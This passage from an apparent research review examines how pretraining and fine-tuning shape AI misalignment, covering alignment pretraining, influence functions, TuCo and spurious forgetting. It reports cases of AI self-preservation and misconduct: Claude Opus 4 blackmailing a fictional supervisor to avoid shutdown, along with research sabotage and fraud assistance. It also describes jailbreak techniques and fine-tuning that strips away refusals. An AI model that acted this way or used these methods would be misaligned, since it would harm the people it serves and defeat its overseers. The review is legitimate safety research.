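Pretraining on text about well-behaved AI also offered no reliable protection against harmful fine-tuning. The researchers trained each of the four assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports, the kind of data that causes emergent misalignment. All of them became broadly misaligned, and no version of pretraining was consistently better than the others. After the financial training, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI recommended absolute censorship when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

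The filtered model also became misaligned, even though its pretraining data contained very little about evil AI. So emergent misalignment doesn't seem to require many stories about rogue AI. But the filter left human villains in the data, so the misalignment could still come from a villainous character that the model learned from other kinds of text.

There are limits to what this suite can establish:

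- Choosing between two described actions is far from carrying one out, and the models were too weak for more realistic tests.
- The researchers could afford only one run of each model, so the differences between rows include an unknown amount of chance.
- The safety examples in post-training were mostly about refusing dangerous or toxic requests, not about deception or seeking power.

The last of these probably matters most. When the prompt said only "You are an AI assistant", post-training lowered the unfiltered model's rate on the article questions only from 45% to 41%. Most of the fall to 34% came from a longer prompt telling the model to be honest and harmless. So the experiment tested whether pretraining's influence survives post-training that largely ignores the behaviour in question. The ordinary Olmo 3 assistant with 7 billion parameters, which was trained on none of the artificial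 documents, chose the misaligned action 13% of the time under the longer prompt. This isn't a controlled comparison, because that model also had roughly ten times as much pretraining and went through reinforcement learning, but it suggests that ordinary web text doesn't make a rate of 34% inevitable.

### How much the later data leave open

Two other groups varied both an early stage and the training that followed, which shows when the early stage matters.

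In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a dispatching job in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained some models on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others on the same amount about dispatchers who pick the cheapest crew. All the models then received the same instruction training and the same 8,192 examples of the job. In every example the fair choice was also the cheapest, so a model couldn't learn from them which motive to follow.

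The researchers then tested the models on cases where the motives conflicted. In a model with about 110 billion parameters, the version midtrained on text about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the version midtrained on text about saving money chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Their later training was identical, so midtraining must have produced the difference.

But when the researchers replaced just 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheap crew beat the fair one, the charter model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The opposite change lowered the other model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92% to 46%.

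In conversation, the reversed charter model still recited the charter's rules and endorsed them about as often as before. Fine-tuning on a few examples had changed how the model acted on the rules without removing its knowledge of them. Asking a model what it values may therefore not reveal how it will act, since the two versions were nearly indistinguishable in conversation.

Baines and colleagues also tried fine-tuning that taught five of the charter's seven rules directly. Models that had never read about the charter learned those five as well as models that had. For the two rules left out of fine-tuning, reading about the charter in the earlier stage raised the largest model's compliance from 19% to 53%. Most of these figures come from a single run in one simple, invented setting.

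Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, found that pretraining and post-training may have to fit together before an effect appears. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents, each judging the text by a written set of values. After the same post-training, a 3-billion-parameter model with these reflections chose the risky option in moral dilemmas about 18 percentage points less often than one without them. The difference was only about 2 points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model with less training, so small experiments may miss such effects.

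The benefit in the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same values in the same manner as the reflections. It didn't appear with ordinary answers to the same questions, so the effect depended on both stages.

Minder and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60%. This changed how well the models resisted attempts to trick them into harmful answers, but it had little effect on their choices in the dilemmas. Both behaviors are loosely called "alignment", but they depended on different stages.

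Another test examined the finished models' habit of often citing numbered articles from the set of values. The researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article, retrained the models, and asked questions that would normally prompt the citation. The model with the reflections still cited the missing articles at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the model without the reflections never did. The remaining citations must have come from pretraining, although most of the habit disappeared with the post-training examples.

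### Anthropic's account of blackmail

Companies have also tried to trace the source of misbehaviour in their own models. The best-documented case began with Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, a study in which Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. It did so up to 96% of the time in some versions of the simulation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the model's behaviour in the blackmail test. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour. Training for other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or safety training might have left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI behaves in a dramatic story. They now think the third is largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat, whereas in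 the blackmail test the model worked on its own with software tools.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that a scaled-down version of the post-training on a smaller model lowered the rate of misaligned behaviour only slightly before levelling off. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. This fits the idea that safety training had taught the model to behave well as Claude without changing how it expected other AIs to behave. When the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's principles and stories about admirable AIs, then gave it general chat training, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories were about blackmail.

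In a social media post quoted in heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic said more bluntly that it believes the original cause of the blackmail was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". The published experiments don't establish that, because Anthropic didn't report training a model without such text to see whether the blackmail stopped. It added good examples instead, and the fact that this helped is only weak evidence about the cause. In *Alignment Pretraining*, adding good documents helped far more than removing text about AI did.

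Changing post-training also reduced misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like the tests. This lowered its average rate of misaligned behaviour across three tests only from 22% to 15%. Adding the ethical reasons for declining to the examples lowered the rate to 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the AI only advised users about their own dilemmas, also lowered it to 3%. If changing either stage can greatly reduce the behaviour, then "it came from pretraining" and "post-training failed to prevent it" describe the same situation, and the third explanation includes both.

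The second explanation, a side effect of training for other skills, is harder to dismiss than the post suggests. The main evidence against it is that models kept improving during reinforcement learning, but that run used only exercises aimed at harmlessness, so it doesn't show what large amounts of training on coding or other tasks might do.

Outside researchers can't settle the question. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that commercial models available only through a company's servers come without a base model for comparison. Anthropic's researchers could work with the base models, so their account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess, but it is still one company's explanation of its own product.

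Results from other groups also differ on how long the effects of such early training last. Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic found that the benefit of the added documents persisted through reinforcement learning. Baines and colleagues cite OpenAI research from March 2026 in which the effects of midtraining tended to disappear once a model learned to reason at length. In their own experiments, reading about the charter made a 34-point difference after supervised examples but only an 8-point difference after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. The choice of rewards may partly explain why the results differ, since Anthropic rewarded the good behaviour that the documents described, while the rewards in Baines and colleagues' experiment favoured neither of the two motives.

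Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the test, but this doesn't prove that the underlying tendency is gone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar scenarios, scored close to zero on the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four other kinds of failure in leading models from that year, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

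### A stored disposition or a different starting point

When a change to pretraining alters the finished assistant, post-training can't have erased every effect of that change. This doesn't mean the old disposition is still stored in the network, because post-training may have stopped before differently pretrained models came to behave alike.

A simple formula shows what that would look like. Suppose post-training moves every model the same fraction of the way from its starting rate x₀ towards a target rate x*, so that the final rate is

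x = x* + c(x₀ − x*)

where c is the fraction of the original distance that remains. Nothing is hidden in this account, and with enough training the differences would vanish. The unfiltered model in *Alignment Pretraining* and the one that read about well-behaved AI fit the formula if c is about 0.68 and the target is about 9.5%. The formula then predicts 24% for the filtered model, which is not far from the actual 28%. For the model that read about misaligned AI it predicts 38%, and the actual figure was 21%.

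So the starting rate can't be all that carries over from pretraining. The cross-tuning experiment also suggests this, since two base models with almost no belief bias ended up with biases in opposite directions. But neither result suggests that fine-tuning masked an old disposition. Post-training changed a model that had learned a tendency to misbehave more than it changed the others, and the base models in the cross-tuning experiment had hardly any bias to mask. It seems more likely that pretraining also affects how a model learns from later examples.

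Measuring how often finished assistants show a behaviour can't distinguish these possibilities much further. That would take a savings test, which compares how quickly models learn the behaviour. The emergent-misalignment test in *Alignment Pretraining* came closest, but it compared how misaligned the models were after the harmful training, not how quickly they became misaligned.

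## Whether influence functions can divide a behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning

Retraining experiments can't check every document that might have shaped a behaviour, because each check would require training a new model. Influence functions work from the existing model. If they could trace a behaviour through fine-tuning to the pretraining data, researchers could work out how much of the behaviour comes from each stage without retraining.

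Influence functions come from statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in 2017. By 2023 researchers had scaled them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, according to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026). But the standard formula covers only one stage of training, and attempts to extend it to more stages have to make assumptions that affect how much of a behaviour is attributed to each stage.

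### How the ordinary formula works

Training changes the weights θ until the average error on the training data stops falling. At that lowest point, the slope of the error is zero in every direction. Suppose a researcher now gives one training example m a little extra weight, ε. The example adds a slope of ε∇ℓ(θ, m), so the lowest point moves. Shifting the weights by Δθ changes the original slope by HΔθ, where H is the curvature of the error, and the new lowest point is where HΔθ + ε∇ℓ(θ, m) = 0. Solving for Δθ and multiplying by ∇φ, the sensitivity of a behaviour φ to the weights, gives

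change in φ = −ε ∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(θ, m)

Paulo and colleagues ranked harmful advice with this formula, in which a push moves the weights less where the error curves steeply.

The derivation of influence functions assumes that training minimised a single error function, that it reached the minimum, and that the order of the examples made no difference. An assistant's training breaks all of these assumptions. Pretraining and fine-tuning use different data and often different error functions, and their order matters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that pooling the data from both stages treats the final weights as optimal for both datasets, but that a model that has forgotten part of its earlier training is no longer optimal for the earlier data.

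The formula can be hard to apply even to a single stage of training. Developers usually stop training before the error reaches its minimum, and in some directions the curvature is zero or negative, so H has no usable inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a small number to the curvature in every direction. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, in *Under the Influence* (2026), note that such remedies also change what the formula estimates.

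One can still compute the ordinary influence-function formula for a fine-tuned language model, using its final weights, the curvature of the fine-tuning error and the slope of the error on a pretraining document. However, the result estimates the effect of adding that document to the fine-tuning data, which could be large even if the document had made no difference in pretraining.

### Carrying a change through fine-tuning

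In *Multi-Stage Influence Function*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2020) worked out how to trace the effect of a change in the pretraining data through fine-tuning. They began with a case in which fine-tuning freezes the pretrained layers and trains only new layers on top. A pretraining document then affects a prediction directly, through the frozen layers, and indirectly, because the new layers are trained on the frozen layers' outputs. Both effects are fairly easy to calculate.

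Influence is harder to calculate when fine-tuning changes the pretrained weights themselves, as modern post-training usually does. The pretrained weights are then only a starting point, and they don't appear in the formula for the fine-tuning minimum. If the fine-tuning error had a single bowl-shaped minimum, every starting point would lead to the same place, and pretraining would have no influence. Real networks have many minima and tend to settle in one near where they started. To represent this, Chen and colleagues added a penalty to the calculation for moving away from the pretrained weights, which makes the fine-tuning minimum depend on them. The penalty was not used in the actual training.

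Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, applied this approach to language models. They treat the fine-tuned weights as the θ that minimises

L_ft(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ_pt‖²

where L_ft is the fine-tuning error, θ_pt is the pretrained weights and α sets the strength of the penalty. The influence of a pretraining document z then takes three steps to calculate:

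1. Extra weight on z moves the pretrained weights by Δθ_pt = −ε H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z), as in the ordinary formula.
2. This moves the point that the penalty pulls towards, so the fine-tuned weights move by Δθ_ft = α (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ Δθ_pt, where I is the identity matrix.
3. The behaviour changes by ∇φ(θ_ft)ᵀ Δθ_ft.

Putting these together gives

change in φ = −ε α ∇φ(θ_ft)ᵀ (H_ft + αI)⁻¹ H_pt⁻¹ ∇ℓ_pt(z)

There are two inverse curvatures because the change has to pass through two minimisations, one for each stage.

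### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight that sets how readily it agrees with users. Pretraining leaves the weight at 10, while the fine-tuning data on their own would favour 0. If the fine-tuning error has curvature h = 9 and the penalty has α = 1, the two pulls balance at (9 × 0 + 1 × 10) / (9 + 1) = 1. Now suppose that removing some documents from pretraining would have left the weight at 8 instead of 10. The fine-tuned weight would then be 0.8 instead of 1. A change of 2 has shrunk to 0.2, so 10% of it survived fine-tuning. In general the surviving fraction is

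α / (h + α)

When h = 0, training on the fine-tuning data does not change the weight, so the whole shift remains. A real network's weights can move in many directions, each with its own curvature, so fine-tuning could overwrite almost all of pretraining's effect in some directions and none of it in others.

The formula in the main part of Bao and colleagues' paper omits the α at the front. Their appendix includes it at first, then drops it because they care only about the ranking of documents, and multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the ranking. But without α, the scores can't be used to calculate what share of a behaviour comes from each stage. A fine-tuning example affects the final weights directly, so its score never contains this α. Bao and colleagues set α to 0.0001 or less, so leaving it out makes pretraining documents look at least 10,000 times more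 influential, relative to fine-tuning examples, than they would under the full formula.

Putting α back wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody trained the model with this penalty, so α has no true value. In the one-weight example, changing α from 1 to 0.0001 lowers the surviving fraction from 10% to about 0.001%. Pretraining's share of the credit would therefore depend heavily on the researcher's choice of α.

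An influence function estimates the effect of a very small change to the training data. Dividing a behaviour between stages would mean estimating the effect of removing a whole stage, which is a much larger change, since a model without pretraining could hardly write a sentence. The method therefore suits questions about particular documents much better than questions about pretraining as a whole.

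### Tracing facts in language models

The curvature of a model with 3 billion weights would fill a table with 9 × 10¹⁸ entries, so Bao and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC. It treats each weight matrix separately and ignores curvature between matrices. For each matrix, it builds the curvature from two much smaller tables, one describing how the inputs vary together and the other how the sensitivity of the error to the outputs varies. It then measures the size of the error's slopes along the main directions in these tables and corrects the curvature accordingly.

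On a small model with about 1.6 million weights, the approximation's rankings had a correlation of 0.61 with those from a much slower calculation, compared with 0.22 for a method that compares slopes but ignores curvature. Once set up, the approximation scored 500 candidate texts in under 4 seconds instead of 15 minutes. The slower calculation was also an influence estimate, so this test shows that the approximation is fairly close to the formula, but not whether the formula predicts what retraining would do.

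Scoring every pretraining document for every question would still take too long, so Bao and colleagues search for documents close in meaning to the question and score only those. This makes sense for facts, since a text about a person's birthplace will probably mention the person. It seems less suitable for dispositions. If a model learned to flatter from letters, novels and product reviews, those texts may not resemble the prompt that makes it flatter.

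The main experiment used BLOOMZ-560m, an assistant fine-tuned from BLOOM-560m. The researchers asked it questions such as where a person was born, then checked how highly each method ranked the sentences that stated the answer. With little damping, the multi-stage score did better than the ordinary influence function, keyword search and two similarity measures, but with damping of 0.0001 it did only about as well as the ordinary influence function and the simple comparison of slopes. Even the best rankings were far from perfect.

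The fine-tuning changed how well the model answered questions more than it changed what the model knew. When the researchers hid a fact in an excerpt of ordinary text, the base model had the right word among its top three guesses 25% of the time and the fine-tuned assistant 26%. When they asked for the fact as a question, the figures were 5% and 46%. This fits the view that knowledge mostly survives fine-tuning, which mainly makes it easier to retrieve.

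When asked where fortune cookies came from, dolly-v2-3b, a model with about 3 billion parameters, answered China. The Wikipedia article with the highest influence score explains that fortune cookies are not a tradition in China, and that bakers in Kyoto made something very similar in the nineteenth century. The article is relevant but contradicts the answer. It may have taught the model to associate fortune cookies with China without teaching it the correct relation between them, or the score may simply be wrong. There is no way to tell which without retraining the model.

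They also traced one stereotyped answer from the same model back to pretraining documents. This example is closer to a disposition, but it too is an illustration rather than a test.

### How well the scores match retraining

Sindlinger and colleagues ran the kind of check that the fortune cookie example lacks, but only for pretraining. They trained pairs of small GPT-2-style models, the first on the full text and the second on the same text without sentences that showed a particular grammatical pattern or stated a particular fact. For cases that only the first model got right, they counted how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences had been removed from the second model's training text.

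The share of the ten highest-scoring sentences that came from the removed text depended on what the model had learned. It was up to 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars". For words such as "himself" it was at most 30%, although keyword search found the relevant sentences every time. For facts it was at most 35%, and at most 26% in a model trained on Wikipedia. In that model, 66% of the highest-scoring sentences mentioned only one half of the fact, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

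Part of the reason may be that the facts didn't depend on a few sentences. The Wikipedia model got 20.5% of the facts that its training text covered reasonably well right, and removing the relevant sentences lowered this by only 3.2 percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues had chosen patterns and facts that seemed likely to come from specific examples. A habit such as deferring to users probably draws on a much wider range of text, which would make it even harder to trace.

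*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting the data. The retraining check by Paulo and colleagues gave more encouraging results, but it covered only the last stage of training. Tracing a behaviour back to pretraining adds another approximation for every stage in between.

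### Following the training run instead

Bae and colleagues avoid the invented penalty by following how a change would pass through the actual updates, an approach called unrolled differentiation. Suppose that leaving out a document would have changed one weight by δ at some point in training. If later training has learning rate η and the error has curvature h, the next update shrinks the change to (1 − ηh)δ. After K updates, the fraction left is

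(1 − ηh)ᴷ ≈ e^(−ηKh)

Calculating exactly how much of a document's effect on a large network survives later training would require saving the network's weights after every update. Bae and colleagues instead divide training into a few segments and treat the learning rate, curvature and average gradients as constant within each. Their method, SOURCE, needs only a handful of checkpoints. For a model trained in two stages, it estimates the document's effect on the weights at the end of the first stage and multiplies it by the fraction that survives the second.

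The surviving fraction now depends on the learning rate and the number of updates, which the developers know, rather than on an arbitrary α. The table compares the two formulas in an invented case. The last column assumes that fine-tuning makes 2,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.0001, so ηK = 0.25.

| Curvature h of the fine-tuning error | Survives, penalty formula with α = 1 | Survives, following the updates |
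|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 50% | 78% |
| 9 | 10% | 11% |
| 36 | 2.7% | 0.01% |

Under each formula, fine-tuning overwrites steep directions and preserves flat ones. But the estimates of how much remains can differ more than a hundredfold, even when they nearly match at one curvature. The updating formula helps explain why Jain and colleagues found wrappers mainly at low learning rates. When η is small, most of what pretraining did to the weights survives in nearly every direction.

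Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by retraining models on random halves of their data and comparing the results with its predictions. It beat the other methods on almost every task, including a language-modelling task with a 120-million-parameter GPT-2. But they tested it across two training stages only on image classifiers. In one test, a network learned to recognise digits rotated to four angles, then trained on a fifth. SOURCE predicted the effect of removing first-stage images better than methods that pooled the data. This is good evidence for the approach, but it doesn't show that SOURCE can trace a language model's disposition back through several stages of post-training. Bao and colleagues couldn't compare their own method with SOURCE because no implementation was available.

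### Influence that changes sign

Both methods give each document a single total. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) argue in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that a total can hide changes in an example's influence, because the same example may help a model at one point in training and harm it at another.

They measure influence separately at each checkpoint. Instead of relying on one set of weights, they sample many slightly different settings w around it, favouring those that fit the training data well. The influence of example i on a behaviour φ is then

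influence = −Cov(ℓᵢ(w), φ(w))

where ℓᵢ is the error on the example and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two quantities rise and fall together. If the settings that predict a piece of text better also flatter more, the covariance is negative and the text has a positive influence on flattery. This calculation, known as the Bayesian influence function, doesn't need an inverse curvature, so it also works on checkpoints from the middle of training.

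Lee and colleagues predicted that influence would change most when a model switches from one way of solving a problem, U, to another, V. If a fraction p of the sampled settings belongs to U, the covariance includes an extra term,

p(1 − p) × (difference in ℓᵢ between U and V) × (difference in φ between U and V)

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the settings are evenly split, 0.09 when the split is 90 to 10, and zero when the switch is complete. Influence can therefore peak midway through a transition, especially for examples where the two solutions disagree most. It can also change sign.

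They checked this in a small network that learned the features of various animals and plants. The network first learned to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. Early on, the dog example helped it learn about sparrows, since both are animals. Later, the same example made sparrows harder to learn, because the network now had to tell mammals from birds. Retraining without the dog showed the same reversal. Removing examples for only short periods had the largest effect at the predicted peak, so in this network, at least, the peaks mark times when the example really matters.

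They found similar changes in Pythia, a family of open language models. Training on opening brackets at first helped the models learn closing brackets, and vice versa, but this became harmful as the models learned to tell the two apart. The influence between tokens that repeat an earlier pattern rose for about 30,000 updates and then fell. Other researchers had seen the ability to copy such patterns peak at roughly the same time. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which defines influence as how far an example moves a model towards its final pretrained weights, also finds that literature had more influence early in pretraining and science and technical subjects had more later.

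If an important document's influence changes sign during training, a method that adds up influence over the whole run could give the document a score near zero. Lee and colleagues warn that this could happen with methods such as SOURCE, although the total might still correctly predict the effect of leaving the document out altogether.

Their experiments don't extend to post-training, but *Alignment Pretraining* may show a document's influence reversing between stages. Adding documents about misaligned AI made the base model choose misaligned actions more often but the finished assistant less often. If that isn't chance, the documents' influence went from harmful to beneficial, and measuring it on only one of the two models would give an incomplete account of their effect.

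The order of training stages also matters within post-training. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* compares five sequences of stages, because a single sequence isn't enough to separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier training.

### Splitting the computation behind an answer

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, divide up a model's computation instead of its training data. Their method requires both the base model and the assistant. As the assistant reads a prompt, each layer adds something to the list of numbers x for each token. The researchers give the same x to the corresponding layer of the base model. What the base layer would have added is the pretraining part P, and the rest of what the assistant's layer added is the fine-tuning part F:

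P = f_base(x)

F = f_assistant(x) − f_base(x)

The two parts always add up to exactly what the assistant's layer did. The researchers total each part over all layers at the prompt's last token, and define the tuning contribution, or TuCo, as

TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

where ‖F‖ and ‖P‖ are the sizes of the totals. If these are 10 and 90, TuCo is 10%.

To test whether the fine-tuning part affects behaviour, they weakened or strengthened it by up to 25% in every layer. Strengthening it by 25% raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%. Choosing the best strength for each subject also improved scores on a broad test of knowledge by 1% to 3% on average. TuCo was higher for conversations than for ordinary web text, as expected if it measures the effect of learning to be an assistant. In eight of the nine models, it distinguished the two with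 an AUROC of at least 0.89.

The results on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past safety training, are more relevant to masking. Nuti and colleagues translated harmful requests into less common languages such as Swahili, added strings of text that a program had optimised to defeat the training, or filled the prompt with examples of harmful answers. All three generally lowered TuCo. In four of six models, prompts that got past the safety training also had clearly lower TuCo than those that failed, with AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.94. The AUROC was 0.66 for another model and 0.51 for Llama 3 8B, on which jailbreaks almost never worked.

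Harmful answers appeared when the fine-tuning part was relatively small, as one would expect if safety training were a mask. This isn't proof, because the experiments that strengthened or weakened the fine-tuning part covered opinions, personality and knowledge, not harmful requests. Unusual prompts might lower TuCo and defeat safety training for separate reasons.

TuCo also can't measure how much of an answer comes from pretraining, because the base layer receives an x that earlier fine-tuned layers have already changed. The pretraining part is therefore not what the base model would have computed by itself. In GPT-2, for example, the toxic neurons that DPO stopped from activating had nearly the same weights as before, so TuCo would count almost all of the drop in their activation as pretraining. A mask could therefore have a large effect on behaviour and still have a small fine-tuning part.

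TuCo can also rise without a change in the model's behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues put more and more examples of refusals before a harmless question, TuCo kept rising even after the model was consistently refusing.

### Why low influence doesn't show removal

All of these methods have a more basic problem with hidden dispositions, because they measure effects on what the model does now. A disposition has little effect on present behaviour whether fine-tuning has masked it or removed it, so the pretraining documents behind it could have low influence in both cases.

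A simplified version of the GPT-2 experiment shows why. Suppose a neuron adds *a* × *v* to the model's score for an insult, where *a* is the neuron's activity and *v* is how strongly it promotes the insult when active. Suppose also that some hostile pretraining texts set *v* to 1. Their influence on the score is then *a* times the fraction of any change in *v* that survives fine-tuning.

| Model | Activity a | Strength v | Fraction of a change in v that survives | Score for the insult | Influence of the hostile texts |
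|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| Fine-tuning masked the insult | 0 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning removed the insult | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Masked, then further training sets a to 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Removed, then further training sets a to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Before any further training, the masked and removed versions have the same score and the same influence, but for different reasons. In the masked version, v keeps every change the texts made to it but has no effect because the neuron is off. In the removed version, the neuron is on, but fine-tuning would have set v to zero whatever the texts had done.

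Measuring the probability of a particular insult, instead of how often the model writes one, doesn't solve this problem, since an inactive neuron adds nothing to that probability either. A prompt that reactivates the neuron would reveal the difference, but the researcher would have to find one first. High influence is easier to interpret, because if removing a pretraining document would noticeably change how an assistant behaves now, fine-tuning can't have erased all of that document's effects.

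It is more informative to measure the influence of pretraining on the model *after* a further update. In the example, further training partly reactivates the neuron, and the hostile texts regain influence only in the masked version. The measurement would be useful even if the new data directly taught the model to write insults. Both versions would then produce insults, but the strength of that tendency would depend on the pretraining data only in the masked version.

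SOURCE could in principle estimate this by treating pretraining, post-training and further fine-tuning as three segments. But a text full of insults may also teach the model what insults mean, which could help it learn from the new data even if the old habit of insulting people were gone. Researchers would therefore need to compare the influence of hostile texts with that of texts that discuss insults without encouraging them. They would also need to try several kinds of further training, because an update that leaves the mask in place would not show whether the habit remains beneath it.

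No published study appears to have used influence functions to divide a behaviour between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* made a rough version of this measurement by retraining models instead, and found no consistent effect of pretraining after harmful fine-tuning. But fine-tuning that makes every model badly misaligned may hide differences that milder fine-tuning would show.

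The nearest direct evidence comes from research on unlearning. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) describes a method that lowers how strongly a model's answers trace back to the data it should forget. When trained on those data again, the model recovered the information more slowly than models treated with several other methods, but not as slowly as a model retrained without the data. Lowering attribution had therefore not fully undone the original training. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison using harmless new data, which ideally should not lead a model retrained without the deleted information to produce it.

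## Whether lost knowledge is erased: forgetting, unlearning and recovery

Influence scores can't show whether fine-tuning removed something or only hid it, so researchers also try to recover what seems lost. They have done this most thoroughly with facts, because a fact has one right answer and experimenters can invent facts that a model couldn't have learned anywhere else.

A model that stops answering correctly may still have the knowledge it needs to answer. Palit and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan recovered lost capabilities by changing only the prompt. Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so those capabilities must have survived the training that seemed to destroy them.

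### Task alignment and underlying knowledge

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, gave this kind of loss its name and split performance into two parts:

task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

"Task alignment" here means the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, such as answering questions in a set format, and is unrelated to alignment with human values. The plus sign does not mean literal addition, because a model with perfect task alignment and no knowledge would still get nothing right.

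To separate the two, the researchers invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They pretrained a model on statements about 100,000 of them, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about the same people, which taught it how to answer but no new facts. They then fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 updates. To find out whether the old facts were still there, the researchers briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. It got nearly 100% right when retrained after those 150 updates, and 96% when retrained at the end of the second round.

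This is a better test than retraining a model on the facts it lost, because the retraining data contained none of the test answers. Nobody can guess an invented person's birthday, so the retraining could only have restored the model's ability to use what it knew, and nearly all the forgetting in this experiment was spurious.

The first 150 updates of the second round changed the weights along nearly the same directions as the first round of fine-tuning had, apparently undoing the first round's changes. Later updates went in different directions, especially in the bottom layers, which process the input first. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried freezing those layers during the second round. This raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44%, and the model still learned the new facts almost perfectly. Mixing in a fifth of the old data gave 77%, but developers don't always have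 the old data.

They also tested whether freezing layers protects safety training. Fine-tuning on ten examples that teach complete obedience can undo an assistant's refusals, and a Llama 2 assistant trained this way complied with 99.8% of harmful requests. It complied with 79.6% when the bottom three layers were frozen, and 1.2% when the bottom six were.

Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that forgetting in safety training is spurious too, but the frozen assistant may have kept refusing partly because it couldn't learn the new obedient behavior. In a separate test, freezing six layers lowered a model's success at learning edited facts from 62% to 51%. They also made an unfrozen assistant about 99% safe again with ten examples of refusals, but to show savings (faster relearning than first-time learning), they would have needed to give the same ten examples to a model that had never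 had safety training.

### Forgetting that undoes itself

Palit and colleagues found a case where a model regained lost facts while training only on new ones. They pretrained a small transformer on facts about 4,000 invented people and randomly divided the possible answers to each question into two halves. The 2,000 people in group A had answers only from the first half, and the 2,000 in group B had answers only from the second. They then fine-tuned the model on facts about 500 new people, using none of the old facts.

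When the new people's answers came from both halves, the model forgot both groups slowly and steadily. When the answers came only from B's half, recall of group B held up fairly well, but recall of group A collapsed to 12%, partly recovered, and then slowly eroded. The model never saw group A again, so the recovery must have come from knowledge that survived the collapse.

The researchers reproduced all three phases in a much simpler network that links keys to answers. A key represents the subject of a fact and the question about it:

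kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a part that all keys share, eᵢ is specific to fact i, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part could come from wording that every question uses, such as "The home town of … is". The network turns each key into an internal state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and computes an answer from the result. Transformers do this rescaling, called normalization, in every layer.

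Training on new facts also moves the state of each old fact a, by an amount that depends on how much their keys overlap:

rate of change of hₐ = −(1/n) Σ_b (k_b · kₐ) δ_b ≈ −α δ̄

Here n is the number of new facts, δ_b is the error signal from new fact b, and δ̄ is the average of these signals. The specific parts of different keys are nearly perpendicular, so any two keys overlap by about α. Every old state therefore moves in the same direction, which produces the common shift.

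The shift is large only if the error signals don't cancel out. In this experiment they don't, because the model at first spreads its guesses over both halves of the answers, while every new answer is in B's half, so all the new facts push the model towards that half. In the simulations, α was 0.5 and there were 128 new facts, so this shared push had a weight of 0.5 in every state, while each new fact's own error had a weight of 1/128 in its own state. The network therefore learned which half the answers were in well before it learned the individual answers.

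Normalization explains the recovery. If s is the size of the shift, then approximately

ds/dt = α√d · σ(σγ_sh − sγ_ind) / (s² + σ²)^(3/2)

where d is how many numbers the state contains and σ is the size of the part of a new fact's state that is specific to that fact. The two γ terms measure how far a direction favours the right answer over the model's current guess. γ_sh does this for the shared direction and γ_ind for the specific parts.

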